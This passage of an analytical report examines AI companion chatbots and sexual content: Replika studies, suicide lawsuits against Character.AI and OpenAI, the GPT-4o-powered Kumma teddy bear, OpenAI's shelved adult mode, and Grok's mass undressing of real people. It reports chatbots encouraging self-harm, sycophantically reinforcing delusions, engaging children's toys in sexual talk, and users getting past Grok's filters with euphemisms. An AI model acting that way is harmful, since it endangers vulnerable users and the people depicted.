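
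In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika when it still had some connection with GPT-3, 30 reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports deserve to be taken seriously because the students volunteered them and are the best witnesses to what they were thinking. But the survey had no comparison group, couldn't include anyone who had died, and covered people who were already unusually lonely. As with a lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a death, nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

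The same product can also both help and harm its users. In the interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), all the Replika users described large benefits to their mental health, but about a third of users across the study's two chatbots also reported negative consequences, such as shame. A 40-year-old woman who had struggled for years to leave her home because of a visible disability credited Replika with helping her overcome her withdrawal. She also described a role-play with it that was traumatic and had lasting effects. A questionnaire asking for one overall rating would have missed most of this.

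### What the experiments leave out about sexual role-play

None of the trials above set out to test sexual role-play, and one deliberately excluded it. For their week-long experiment on loneliness, De Freitas and his colleagues used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. They feared that OpenAI would ban their account over explicit language, so they ran the conversations through OpenAI's classifier and replaced anything it flagged with "[Harmful content]". OpenAI's rules against sexual role-play thus limited what independent researchers could learn about it.

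Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT, which discouraged erotica. Kirk and colleagues assigned personal or political topics. Guingrich and Graziano used Replika but did not study sexual use separately. The year-long survey of Character.AI users came closer to doing so, but only about a dozen of the 331 people still using chatbots described them as romantic or intimate partners, too few to analyse.

Some of the findings probably carry over to sexual role-play. A companion that says "before you go" should be able to delay a user whatever the topic. An affectionate sexual conversation could also plausibly relieve loneliness briefly, and its novelty could plausibly fade over a month. The finding that friendly conversation about work has no effect on well-being is much less safe to extend to sexual role-play. Sexual role-play could involve compulsion, shame or changed expectations of a human partner,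 and it could also give people a harmless outlet or help them talk about what they want.

OpenAI's product safety team reportedly worried in 2021 that volatile sexual exchanges could endanger users who were already struggling. These trials do not show whether that concern was right. Researchers could test part of it without assigning erotica to anyone, by recruiting adults who already use a companion service that permits sexual content and paying a random half of them to stop for a month. The result would apply only to people willing to stop.

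### The lawsuits over deaths

Experiments with healthy adults can't measure rare disasters. Most of what is publicly known about these disasters comes from court cases, which contain real conversations as presented by one side's lawyers.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot drew Setzer into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, but in May 2025 the judge declined to treat the output as speech at that stage and refused to dismiss most of the claims.

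The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Families had brought the others in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms, Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury therefore decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, and the settlement isn't an admission that it did. Companies settle both weak and strong cases, particularly when a trial would mean having a dead child's messages read in court.

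OpenAI faced a similar suit in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its November court response, it denied causing the death, arguing that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's rules by bypassing its safeguards. Seven more suits followed that month, four of them over suicides. Most of the seven involved adults.

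OpenAI's acknowledgement matters more for other users than the dispute over blame, because companionship consists largely of long conversations. The lawsuits are not evidence of how often chatbots contribute to deaths, because among hundreds of millions of users, many will die by suicide whether or not the product affects anyone's risk. The cases also provide little evidence about API customers, because Character.AI and OpenAI ran their own models in their own apps and held the users' accounts themselves.

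### The teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

Kumma was a talking teddy bear for children that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99. It generated its replies with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so FoloToy was the developer and OpenAI the provider. The end user might be too young to read a usage policy.

The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested Kumma, an AI teddy bear, in conversations lasting up to an hour and published its report on 13 November 2025. AFP reported that when the testers brought up "kink", Kumma immediately went into detail and asked about the user's own sexual preferences. PIRG was surprised by how quickly the bear would take a single sexual topic and "run with it", according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. The bear became more graphic and introduced sexual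 ideas of its own. It also told the testers where to find dangerous objects and how to light matches.

The testers were adults who raised the subject themselves, and PIRG did not document a child having such a conversation, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happened in homes. It is still strong evidence that the product was unsafe, because a child can easily repeat a word from school, and a toy should then change the subject. The hour-long sessions were a fair test because children talk to toys for that long.

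In the week after PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, a spokesperson said in an email quoted by Michigan Public (2025). OpenAI's classifier could have flagged sexual text from FoloToy's account, but the text alone would not have revealed that it was coming from a teddy bear. The rules OpenAI had dropped three years earlier would have required FoloToy to submit the product for approval and describe its end users before launch. A reviewer might still have missed the sexual content but would almost certainly have seen that the product was for children.

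FoloToy took Kumma off sale for a safety review and was selling it again before the end of November. The bear later ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to FoloToy's website as cited by AFP. OpenAI had stopped supplying its model for the toy within days of the report, but it could not recall the bears or choose the replacement model.

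## OpenAI's plan to allow erotica and its withdrawal, 2024–2026

In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear after testers found that the toy would talk about sex. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the plan a month earlier, with a launch due in December, but OpenAI never launched it. The company had been considering the idea since at least 2024, for both the API and ChatGPT.

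### What the Model Spec allowed

On 8 May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave in the API and ChatGPT (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). Under one rule, models were not to produce content inappropriate in a professional setting, such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. OpenAI illustrated the rule with a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* reported that the correct answer was "Sorry, I can't help with that."

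Below the rule, OpenAI added that it was "exploring whether we can responsibly provide" such content in age-appropriate contexts. Its reason, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, was that developers and users should be free to use its services as they see fit within its usage policies. A spokesperson then told Quartz that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". Whether that ruled out erotica, the first item on OpenAI's list, depends on what counts as pornography.

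OpenAI loosened the Spec in February 2025, citing "intellectual freedom", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes as the principle that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The post does not mention erotica, but the new Spec did. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the only content it prohibited in all circumstances was sexual content involving minors. Erotica became "sensitive" content, which a model could produce in some contexts.

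*Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) accurately describes this change as permitting written erotica "in appropriate contexts", but the permission was narrow. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) still told models not to generate erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. OpenAI's example of the train shows that "artistic" did not cover just any short story, because the model should now write a "non-graphic but still steamy" version and leave out the explicit part. The model could also translate or correct an explicit scene that the user had supplied, but could not add to it.

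OpenAI's comment on the rule had also changed. In 2024 it had been exploring whether it could allow erotica. Now it wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring "how to let developers and users generate erotica". It ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

### Altman's announcement and the case for it

In August 2025, two months before announcing the plan to allow erotica, Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. He said OpenAI could do things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal, and that "sometimes we do get tempted," according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

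On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases, and that verified adults would get erotica in December. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being hours earlier, and Altman's staff had no warning of the post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

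That week Altman also promised a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend and seem very "human-like" if the user wanted. This promise got less attention than the erotica but may matter more for emotional attachment, which was reportedly OpenAI's main reason for banning erotica in 2021.

Altman's main argument was that adults should be free to choose. When people objected, he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to the way society treats R-rated films. This is a strong argument against a ban based on taste, since erotica is legal for adults in most places and a story about invented people doesn't harm them. It is a weaker answer to the worry about attachment, because a film doesn't respond to its viewer. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* asks why a chatbot's erotic story should be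 treated differently from a romance novel, but also points out that ChatGPT can respond to a user's emotions and adapt a fantasy as it goes.

Another argument for allowing erotica was that users wanted it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users". Some users had protested that summer when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model they had formed friendships and romances with. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and OpenAI brought it back.

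The surveys that journalists cited are less helpful. In one, nearly a third of 1,012 American adults said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* cites another, in which about a fifth had chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner. The second figure should be larger, because anyone who has had a relationship with a chatbot has presumably chatted with it. The surveys must have reached different people or used "relationship" very differently. Nolan also cites a survey in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Chatterji and colleagues' finding that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

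Altman also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal. The investment firm Ark Invest estimated that AI platforms for adult content had raised their share of a market once dominated by OnlyFans from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year. But neither this estimate nor the surveys shows how many people would have subscribed to ChatGPT because of erotica.

Finally, a refusal by OpenAI would not make AI erotica disappear. Elon Musk's company xAI already offered a sexualised companion called Ani, and people could use open-weight models. Steven Adler had described the same reasoning inside OpenAI, where it mattered whether a competitor already allowed something. This reasoning is fair when applied to any single refusal, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who had never looked for a companion app, and an adult mode would have offered them one.

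### Adler asks for evidence

Critics responded within days. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT because they wouldn't trust its age checks, and added that nobody yet knew how addictive language models could be for young adults. The lawyer Jenny Kim accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs".

Adler led the product safety team when OpenAI banned erotica. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, he wrote that Altman had offered little evidence that the mental health risks were under control, and that a company claiming to have fixed such a problem should prove it. He did not say that OpenAI should never allow erotica.

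Adler distrusted OpenAI because of its recent record. In the spring of 2025 it had released, then withdrawn, a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although Adler says a test costs less than $10 in computing power. He wanted OpenAI to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, much as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other safety data. That week OpenAI had published figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis, but no earlier ones, so readers couldn't tell whether anything had improved.

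OpenAI does not seem to have answered Adler directly. Its closest response is the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which it published on 27 October alongside those figures. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October. OpenAI reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Adler wanted this kind of before-and-after comparison, but it measures how the model responds to people in distress, not whether fewer people become distressed, and it doesn't cover erotica.

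Adler's quarterly reports would also have had limits, because the share of users who show signs of psychosis depends on who uses ChatGPT and how OpenAI looks for the signs, as well as on what the model does. Still, they would have shown whether the share jumped after an adult mode launched. OpenAI could have learned more by offering the mode to a randomly chosen half of the adults who asked for it and comparing the two groups after a few months.

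### Objections inside OpenAI

OpenAI did not launch the adult mode in December. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reported that, according to Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, the company now planned to introduce it in early 2026. In January, OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, the advisers it had announced on the day of Altman's post. OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead, but the members unanimously objected. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

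The unanimous objection of a council that OpenAI had picked itself deserves some weight, but the council offered its judgement rather than new data. Researchers had hardly studied sexual role-play with chatbots, so neither the council nor Altman had much direct evidence about whether it was safe.

Employees' concerns included compulsive use, a drift toward increasingly extreme content, and people giving up real relationships for erotic chats. Ryan Beiermeister, who led the product policy team, reportedly warned colleagues that OpenAI's systems for blocking child exploitation content were too weak. She also thought keeping teenagers out would be much harder than executives believed.

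OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early 2026, citing an allegation of discrimination and saying the dismissal was unrelated to any objection she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissal came soon after she raised her concerns. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a connection, and no public evidence settles who is right. Later reports supported both of her warnings, whatever the reason for her dismissal.

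One of those reports, from the Financial Times, is summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI had spent years training its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the training data included sexual material, the models also wrote about illegal acts such as incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out. Latitude had faced a similar problem with AI Dungeon, where some of the unsafe content came from the fine-tuning data. OpenAI planned to begin with text only, without erotic images, voice or video, which would have avoided some risks, but the models could still have written about illegal acts.

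### Telling teenagers from adults

The plan also depended on knowing who was an adult. In December 2025 OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, using a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that when the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the under-18 version, which is more careful about romantic and sexual role-play, among other things. Adults given this version by mistake can verify their age.

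The Wall Street Journal reported that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have misclassified about 12 million of them. If one in ten of those had looked for erotica, that would be 1.2 million children a week.

Other reports describe the error differently. The Next Web gives a rate of about 10% and interprets it as the share of users of any age whom the system could misclassify, while Axios gives a rate above 10%. These may be loose versions of the same figure, but all the reports could be right if the system misjudged 12% of minors and about 10% of adults.

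Like OpenAI's content classifier, a system of this kind typically produces a score, and OpenAI has to choose a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more minors but also more adults who behave like teenagers, for instance by asking for help with algebra. The table shows how this could work with 100 million minors and, as a round number, 700 million adults. The second row uses the error rates from the reports. I calculated the other rows by assuming that minors' and adults' scores form two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

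| Minors classed as adults | Number of minors | Adults classed as minors | Number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 million | 5% | 35 million |
| 12% | 12 million | 10% | 70 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 21% | 147 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 45% | 315 million |

As the threshold gets stricter, the system blocks more adults for each additional minor it keeps out. Going from 12% to 5% keeps out 7 million more minors and blocks 77 million more adults, or 11 for each minor. Going from 5% to 1% blocks 42 more adults for each additional minor kept out, and a million minors still get through. The real curves may have different shapes, but any system whose scores for adults and minors overlap will have this problem, and only a better predictor could reduce both kinds of error at once.

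Wrongly blocked adults could still have gained access by proving their age, losing some privacy and a few minutes. Minors mistaken for adults would have faced no such check. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults", but according to The Next Web, OpenAI relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. Requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted the adult mode would have made the 12% error much less important, but many adults would probably have refused to attach an identity document to their sexual fantasies.

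### What the API allowed in the same months

Altman's promise concerned ChatGPT. OpenAI had written that it was exploring erotica for the API too, but it does not appear to have set a date, and the existing rules still applied to developers.

In 2024, OpenAI's usage policies required developers to keep their apps suitable for children, which excluded "sexually explicit or suggestive content" unless it was scientific or educational, and the Model Spec required the model to refuse requests for such content. OpenAI's new usage policies took effect on 29 October 2025. One user then complained on OpenAI's community forum that the model still refused requests the policy allowed.

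The Model Spec's restriction on erotica applied to the API regardless of what the usage policies permitted. It had "system" authority, a level in OpenAI's chain of command that developers could not override. The model was supposed to decline to write explicit scenes even if the developer's system prompt said that all users were adults who had asked for them.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, though, and OpenAI admits that the models don't fully follow it. Kumma discussed sexual kinks through the API within weeks of the October version. So the API's models were less strict in practice than its rules, at least in the case of GPT-4o in a long conversation.

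An adult mode would also have been harder to offer through the API. OpenAI has no end-user accounts there to predict ages from, so it would have had to rely on each developer to check users' ages properly.

### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the adult mode again. It said it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay, but the mode was still coming. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI confirmed this and said it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. OpenAI thus came close to conceding Adler's point, since Altman had said in October that the company could already relax its restrictions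 safely.

Some investors had also objected. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that these investors thought the "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. According to Axios, the scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok had alarmed them. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and had just listed these lawsuits among the main risks to its business. Some employees could not see how erotica served OpenAI's mission to build AI that benefits humanity.

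It is unclear which objection decided the matter. OpenAI knew about the council's concerns in January and continued anyway, which suggests that warnings about users' welfare were not enough on their own. By late March it had also learned more about its age-prediction errors and training problems, either of which could have justified a delay. But that same week it closed its unprofitable video app, Sora, and investors wanted it to concentrate on a "super app" combining ChatGPT with coding assistants, so it may have dropped erotica partly because the product was risky and outside that focus.

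In August 2025, Altman described turning down a sex bot as giving up revenue for the sake of the mission. If the investors were right, erotica would have brought in little revenue. The decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would refuse a product on safety grounds if it expected to make a lot of money from it.

### Developments since March 2026

OpenAI has not revived the plan. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

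OpenAI has instead done more to separate teenagers from adults. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on explicit sexual content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records a change to the Model Spec on the same day to clarify what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, notes that the teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He takes this as an admission that OpenAI could remove harmful features for adults and chooses not to. That goes too far, because a restriction that makes sense for a 14-year-old can be paternalistic for a 40-year-old. But adults can become attached too, as Replika's users did, and OpenAI's council had raised dependence as a problem separate from children's access.

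*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version in October and found that its promised guardrails were not working properly. Even perfect age prediction would protect teenagers only as well as the teen version's guardrails do.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency. Those two values conflict over erotica. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command essentially unchanged. Developers therefore still cannot override the rules OpenAI reserves for itself.

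## Safety missions and commercial demand: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI compared

OpenAI spent almost two years considering erotica before it shelved the idea in March 2026. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already declined to meet the same demand. By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI built sexual features into its chatbot, Grok, and used them in its marketing.

### What the four companies allow

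Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to give safety more weight, and it has the strictest written rule on sexual content of the four companies. Its *Usage Policy* forbids depicting or requesting sex acts, generating content about sexual fetishes or fantasies, and "erotic chats". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current version to 12 November 2026, but an earlier version also barred pornographic content. The ban applies to developers, their end users and people who use Claude directly. It lists no exception for verified adults or for art, so a literal reading would forbid a sex scene in a serious novel.

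Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a description of how the model should behave published in January 2026, lets developers loosen or tighten many of Claude's other defaults within the limits of Anthropic's policies. Nora's developer could therefore have Claude play an affectionate bookseller, provided the app told Daniel he was talking to an AI, but could not enable sex scenes. Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards, and lets certain government customers negotiate their own restrictions. It could in principle vet adult entertainment companies in the same way, but it has chosen not to serve that market.

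In 2025, Google's general policy for generative AI forbade content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with some exceptions for educational and artistic uses. Its terms also barred developers from using the Gemini API in services likely to attract under-18s. But developers could weaken or switch off the API's filter for sexually explicit content. Only certain protections, such as those against content that endangers children, always stayed on. Developers who switched off the filter still had to follow the policy, but Google largely trusted them to do so.

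Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the bluntest refusal. In October 2025, days after Sam Altman promised erotica, Suleyman said that Microsoft would not provide it and that other companies would. He was speaking about Microsoft's own products, and the company could still profit from others that took a different view, because it owned a large stake in OpenAI and had been selling access to Grok through its cloud since May.

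xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. In SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, the company says it aims to "maximize your control over how you use our Service". It has no general ban on sexual content. It prohibits undressing real people, depicting anyone's likeness pornographically and sexualising children, and the same rules apply to developers. A developer could build an erotic version of Nora on this API. The policy does not mention checking Daniel's age, although it requires developers to obey local law, which might.

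xAI also sells sexual companions itself. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Grok's companions engaged in explicit role-play and rewarded users for coming back. Users could raise their "relationship level" or keep up a daily streak to unlock special clothing, and the app sent notifications inviting them to continue a sexual scene. In long conversations, even the companions built for teenagers began answering in the adult characters' voices, with explicit content. Common Sense Media concluded that these features create dependency. That is plausible, but it had tested the product and had not followed its users over time.

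### How Grok came to undress strangers

Grok has been able to generate images since August 2024. In July 2025 xAI released a new version of its image and video tool with a "spicy" mode, which removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. The new model was also better at keeping a person's face recognisable when it edited their photograph, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

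On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, Musk's social network, including pictures that other people had posted. Users could also reply to somebody's photograph, tag the @Grok account and describe the change they wanted. Grok then posted the result in the same public thread, where the person in the photograph and people they knew could see it. Users used Grok to make women and children in photographs appear undressed and in sexual poses.

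xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round its safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Virginia's attorney general blames the company's design. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the state alleges that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Both accounts could be true. Any filter will miss some euphemisms, but a model with instructions to assume good intent will probably miss more of them.

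The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, about 41% of its image posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images, found that 65% were sexualised, and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This gave an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 that appeared to show children.

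The figure for children is the least certain. It is based on only about 100 images in a sample of 20,000, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages add further uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) restates the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which is firmer than the method allows. A sexualised image is also not necessarily nude or illegal. The two overall estimates are close enough, given that they counted different things, to leave no real doubt that there were millions.

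Grok produced all 3 million of the images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count after xAI knew it had a problem and before it limited access. xAI told the commissioner that it began investigating on 28 December, the same day that the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The count covers 29 December to 8 January, and xAI first restricted the feature on 9 January.

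### What xAI changed

The 9 January restriction let only subscribers generate or edit images on X, but anyone could still make images for free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January xAI said it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this applied to subscribers too.

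Virginia's lawsuit argues that the paywall did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". There is some evidence that the paywall also reduced the abuse. The non-profit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it collected between 25 December and 1 January, but in about 10% of those from 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall probably came before the block on editing real people. But a smaller share can still be a lot of images, and xAI was now charging for the ones made on X.

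Later reports suggest that the block was incomplete. Virginia alleges that people could still make such images through the standalone app and website, and that xAI was slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit fakes still on the service. SpaceXSI says it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics" and reports offenders to the police.

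### What regulators and courts did

| Where | Action in 2026 | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Announced temporary bans on Grok in January | The first countries to block it |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Still open |
| European Union | The Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January | Undecided |
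| Netherlands | An Amsterdam court banned Grok from undressing people without consent on 26 March | €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million |
| Canada | The privacy commissioner upheld its complaints on 11 June | No power to fine |
| United States | Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November | Pending |

The Dutch order came sooner after the scandal than any other binding ruling covered here. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) describes it as one of the first times a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for making such a tool. The court also barred X from offering Grok while it could still produce illegal images, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But the penalty stops growing after 100 days, when it reaches €10 million. That is a small sum for SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation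 of $1.75 trillion, according to The Jerusalem Post.

In February the British regulator Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. It could therefore pursue X, the social network that displayed the images, but not the company that made the model. In October Ofcom dropped its inquiry into X's duties towards children, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content. It could fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue.

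The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks before deploying Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). There is reason to doubt that it did, because X had to publish yearly reports on the risks of its service, and Vergnolle found that none of the three it had produced assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

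Canada's privacy commissioner gave the most useful reasoning for other providers. xAI and X argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, so the companies did not have to obtain consent from the people in the photographs. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The commissioner advised X to suspend Grok until it had better safeguards, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), but could not force X to comply.

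xAI has since taken its view of responsibility to court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was meanwhile facing suits that argued the opposite. A court doesn't have to choose. A user who asks for an illegal image can be guilty of a crime even if the company was careless in supplying it.

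### Five ways to handle demand a company doesn't want

A provider that is uneasy about a popular use has more options than serving it or refusing it:

| Method | Example | Cost in revenue | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid it | Anthropic's ban on erotic chats | Whatever those customers would have paid | The provider must find people who break the rule |
| Permit it with age checks | Pornography on X | Adults who won't prove their age | Some minors get through |
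| Leave it to developers | Google's adjustable filter | Little | The provider depends on each developer's care |
| Route it to another model | AI Dungeon in 2021 | The fees for diverted requests | The provider no longer sees those requests |
| Have a rule but not enforce it | Romantic bots in OpenAI's GPT Store | Little at first | Customers learn to ignore the rule |

No provider has published what any of these methods cost it, so the revenue column shows only what kind of income is at stake.

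Forbidding a use makes it easier to police. Workers at xAI told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material (*Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*). Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, said that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" ends up with more grey areas. A ban doesn't prevent all misuse, though. Criminals ran a sex-chat service on Claude through stolen accounts in 2024, and a Chinese studio used it for fake dating profiles in 2026.

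X permits pornography behind an age gate, which is simpler than checking ages in a chatbot because someone can label a picture before anyone else sees it. Even so, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) found that accounts with no proof of age could still see pornography in certain circumstances. The fault was narrow, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it, but getting it fixed took a regulator with legal powers to demand information. An API provider that allowed erotica would have to find similar faults in hundreds of apps.

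Even strict providers commonly leave safeguards to developers. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes developers responsible for safeguards in their own products, while the company monitors API traffic for violations. This is sensible when developers know more than the provider, as they usually do about who their users are. It works badly when the developer is careless, as the maker of the Kumma teddy bear was.

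When OpenAI let Latitude divert AI Dungeon's flagged requests to another model, it lost the fees for those requests but kept a large customer. xAI's paywall similarly shifted requests elsewhere, though within the same company. It blocked non-subscribers from the image tools on X, where everyone could see the results, and left the same tools free in an app where results were private by default. This probably spared some victims public humiliation, but it also made the remaining abuse harder to count. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful images the standalone product had generated.

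Weak enforcement costs a company little until something goes wrong. SpaceX warned investors that Grok's permissive modes could bring lawsuits, an advertiser backlash and limits on where it could sell its products, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk*. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that the company had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, although other disputes may account for part of that. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, so it would have to prove 200,000 of them to win another $500 million. That is a large sum for a chatbot feature, but only about 0.03% of the valuation SpaceX was seeking.

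### Whether revenue pays for safety

OpenAI gave this argument in 2020 as a reason for selling access to its models. The strongest version of the argument is that research on the safety of advanced models requires advanced models, which are expensive to build and run. A company without customers would have to drop that research or depend on investors, who have demands of their own. On this view, turning away lawful business hurts safety as well as profit.

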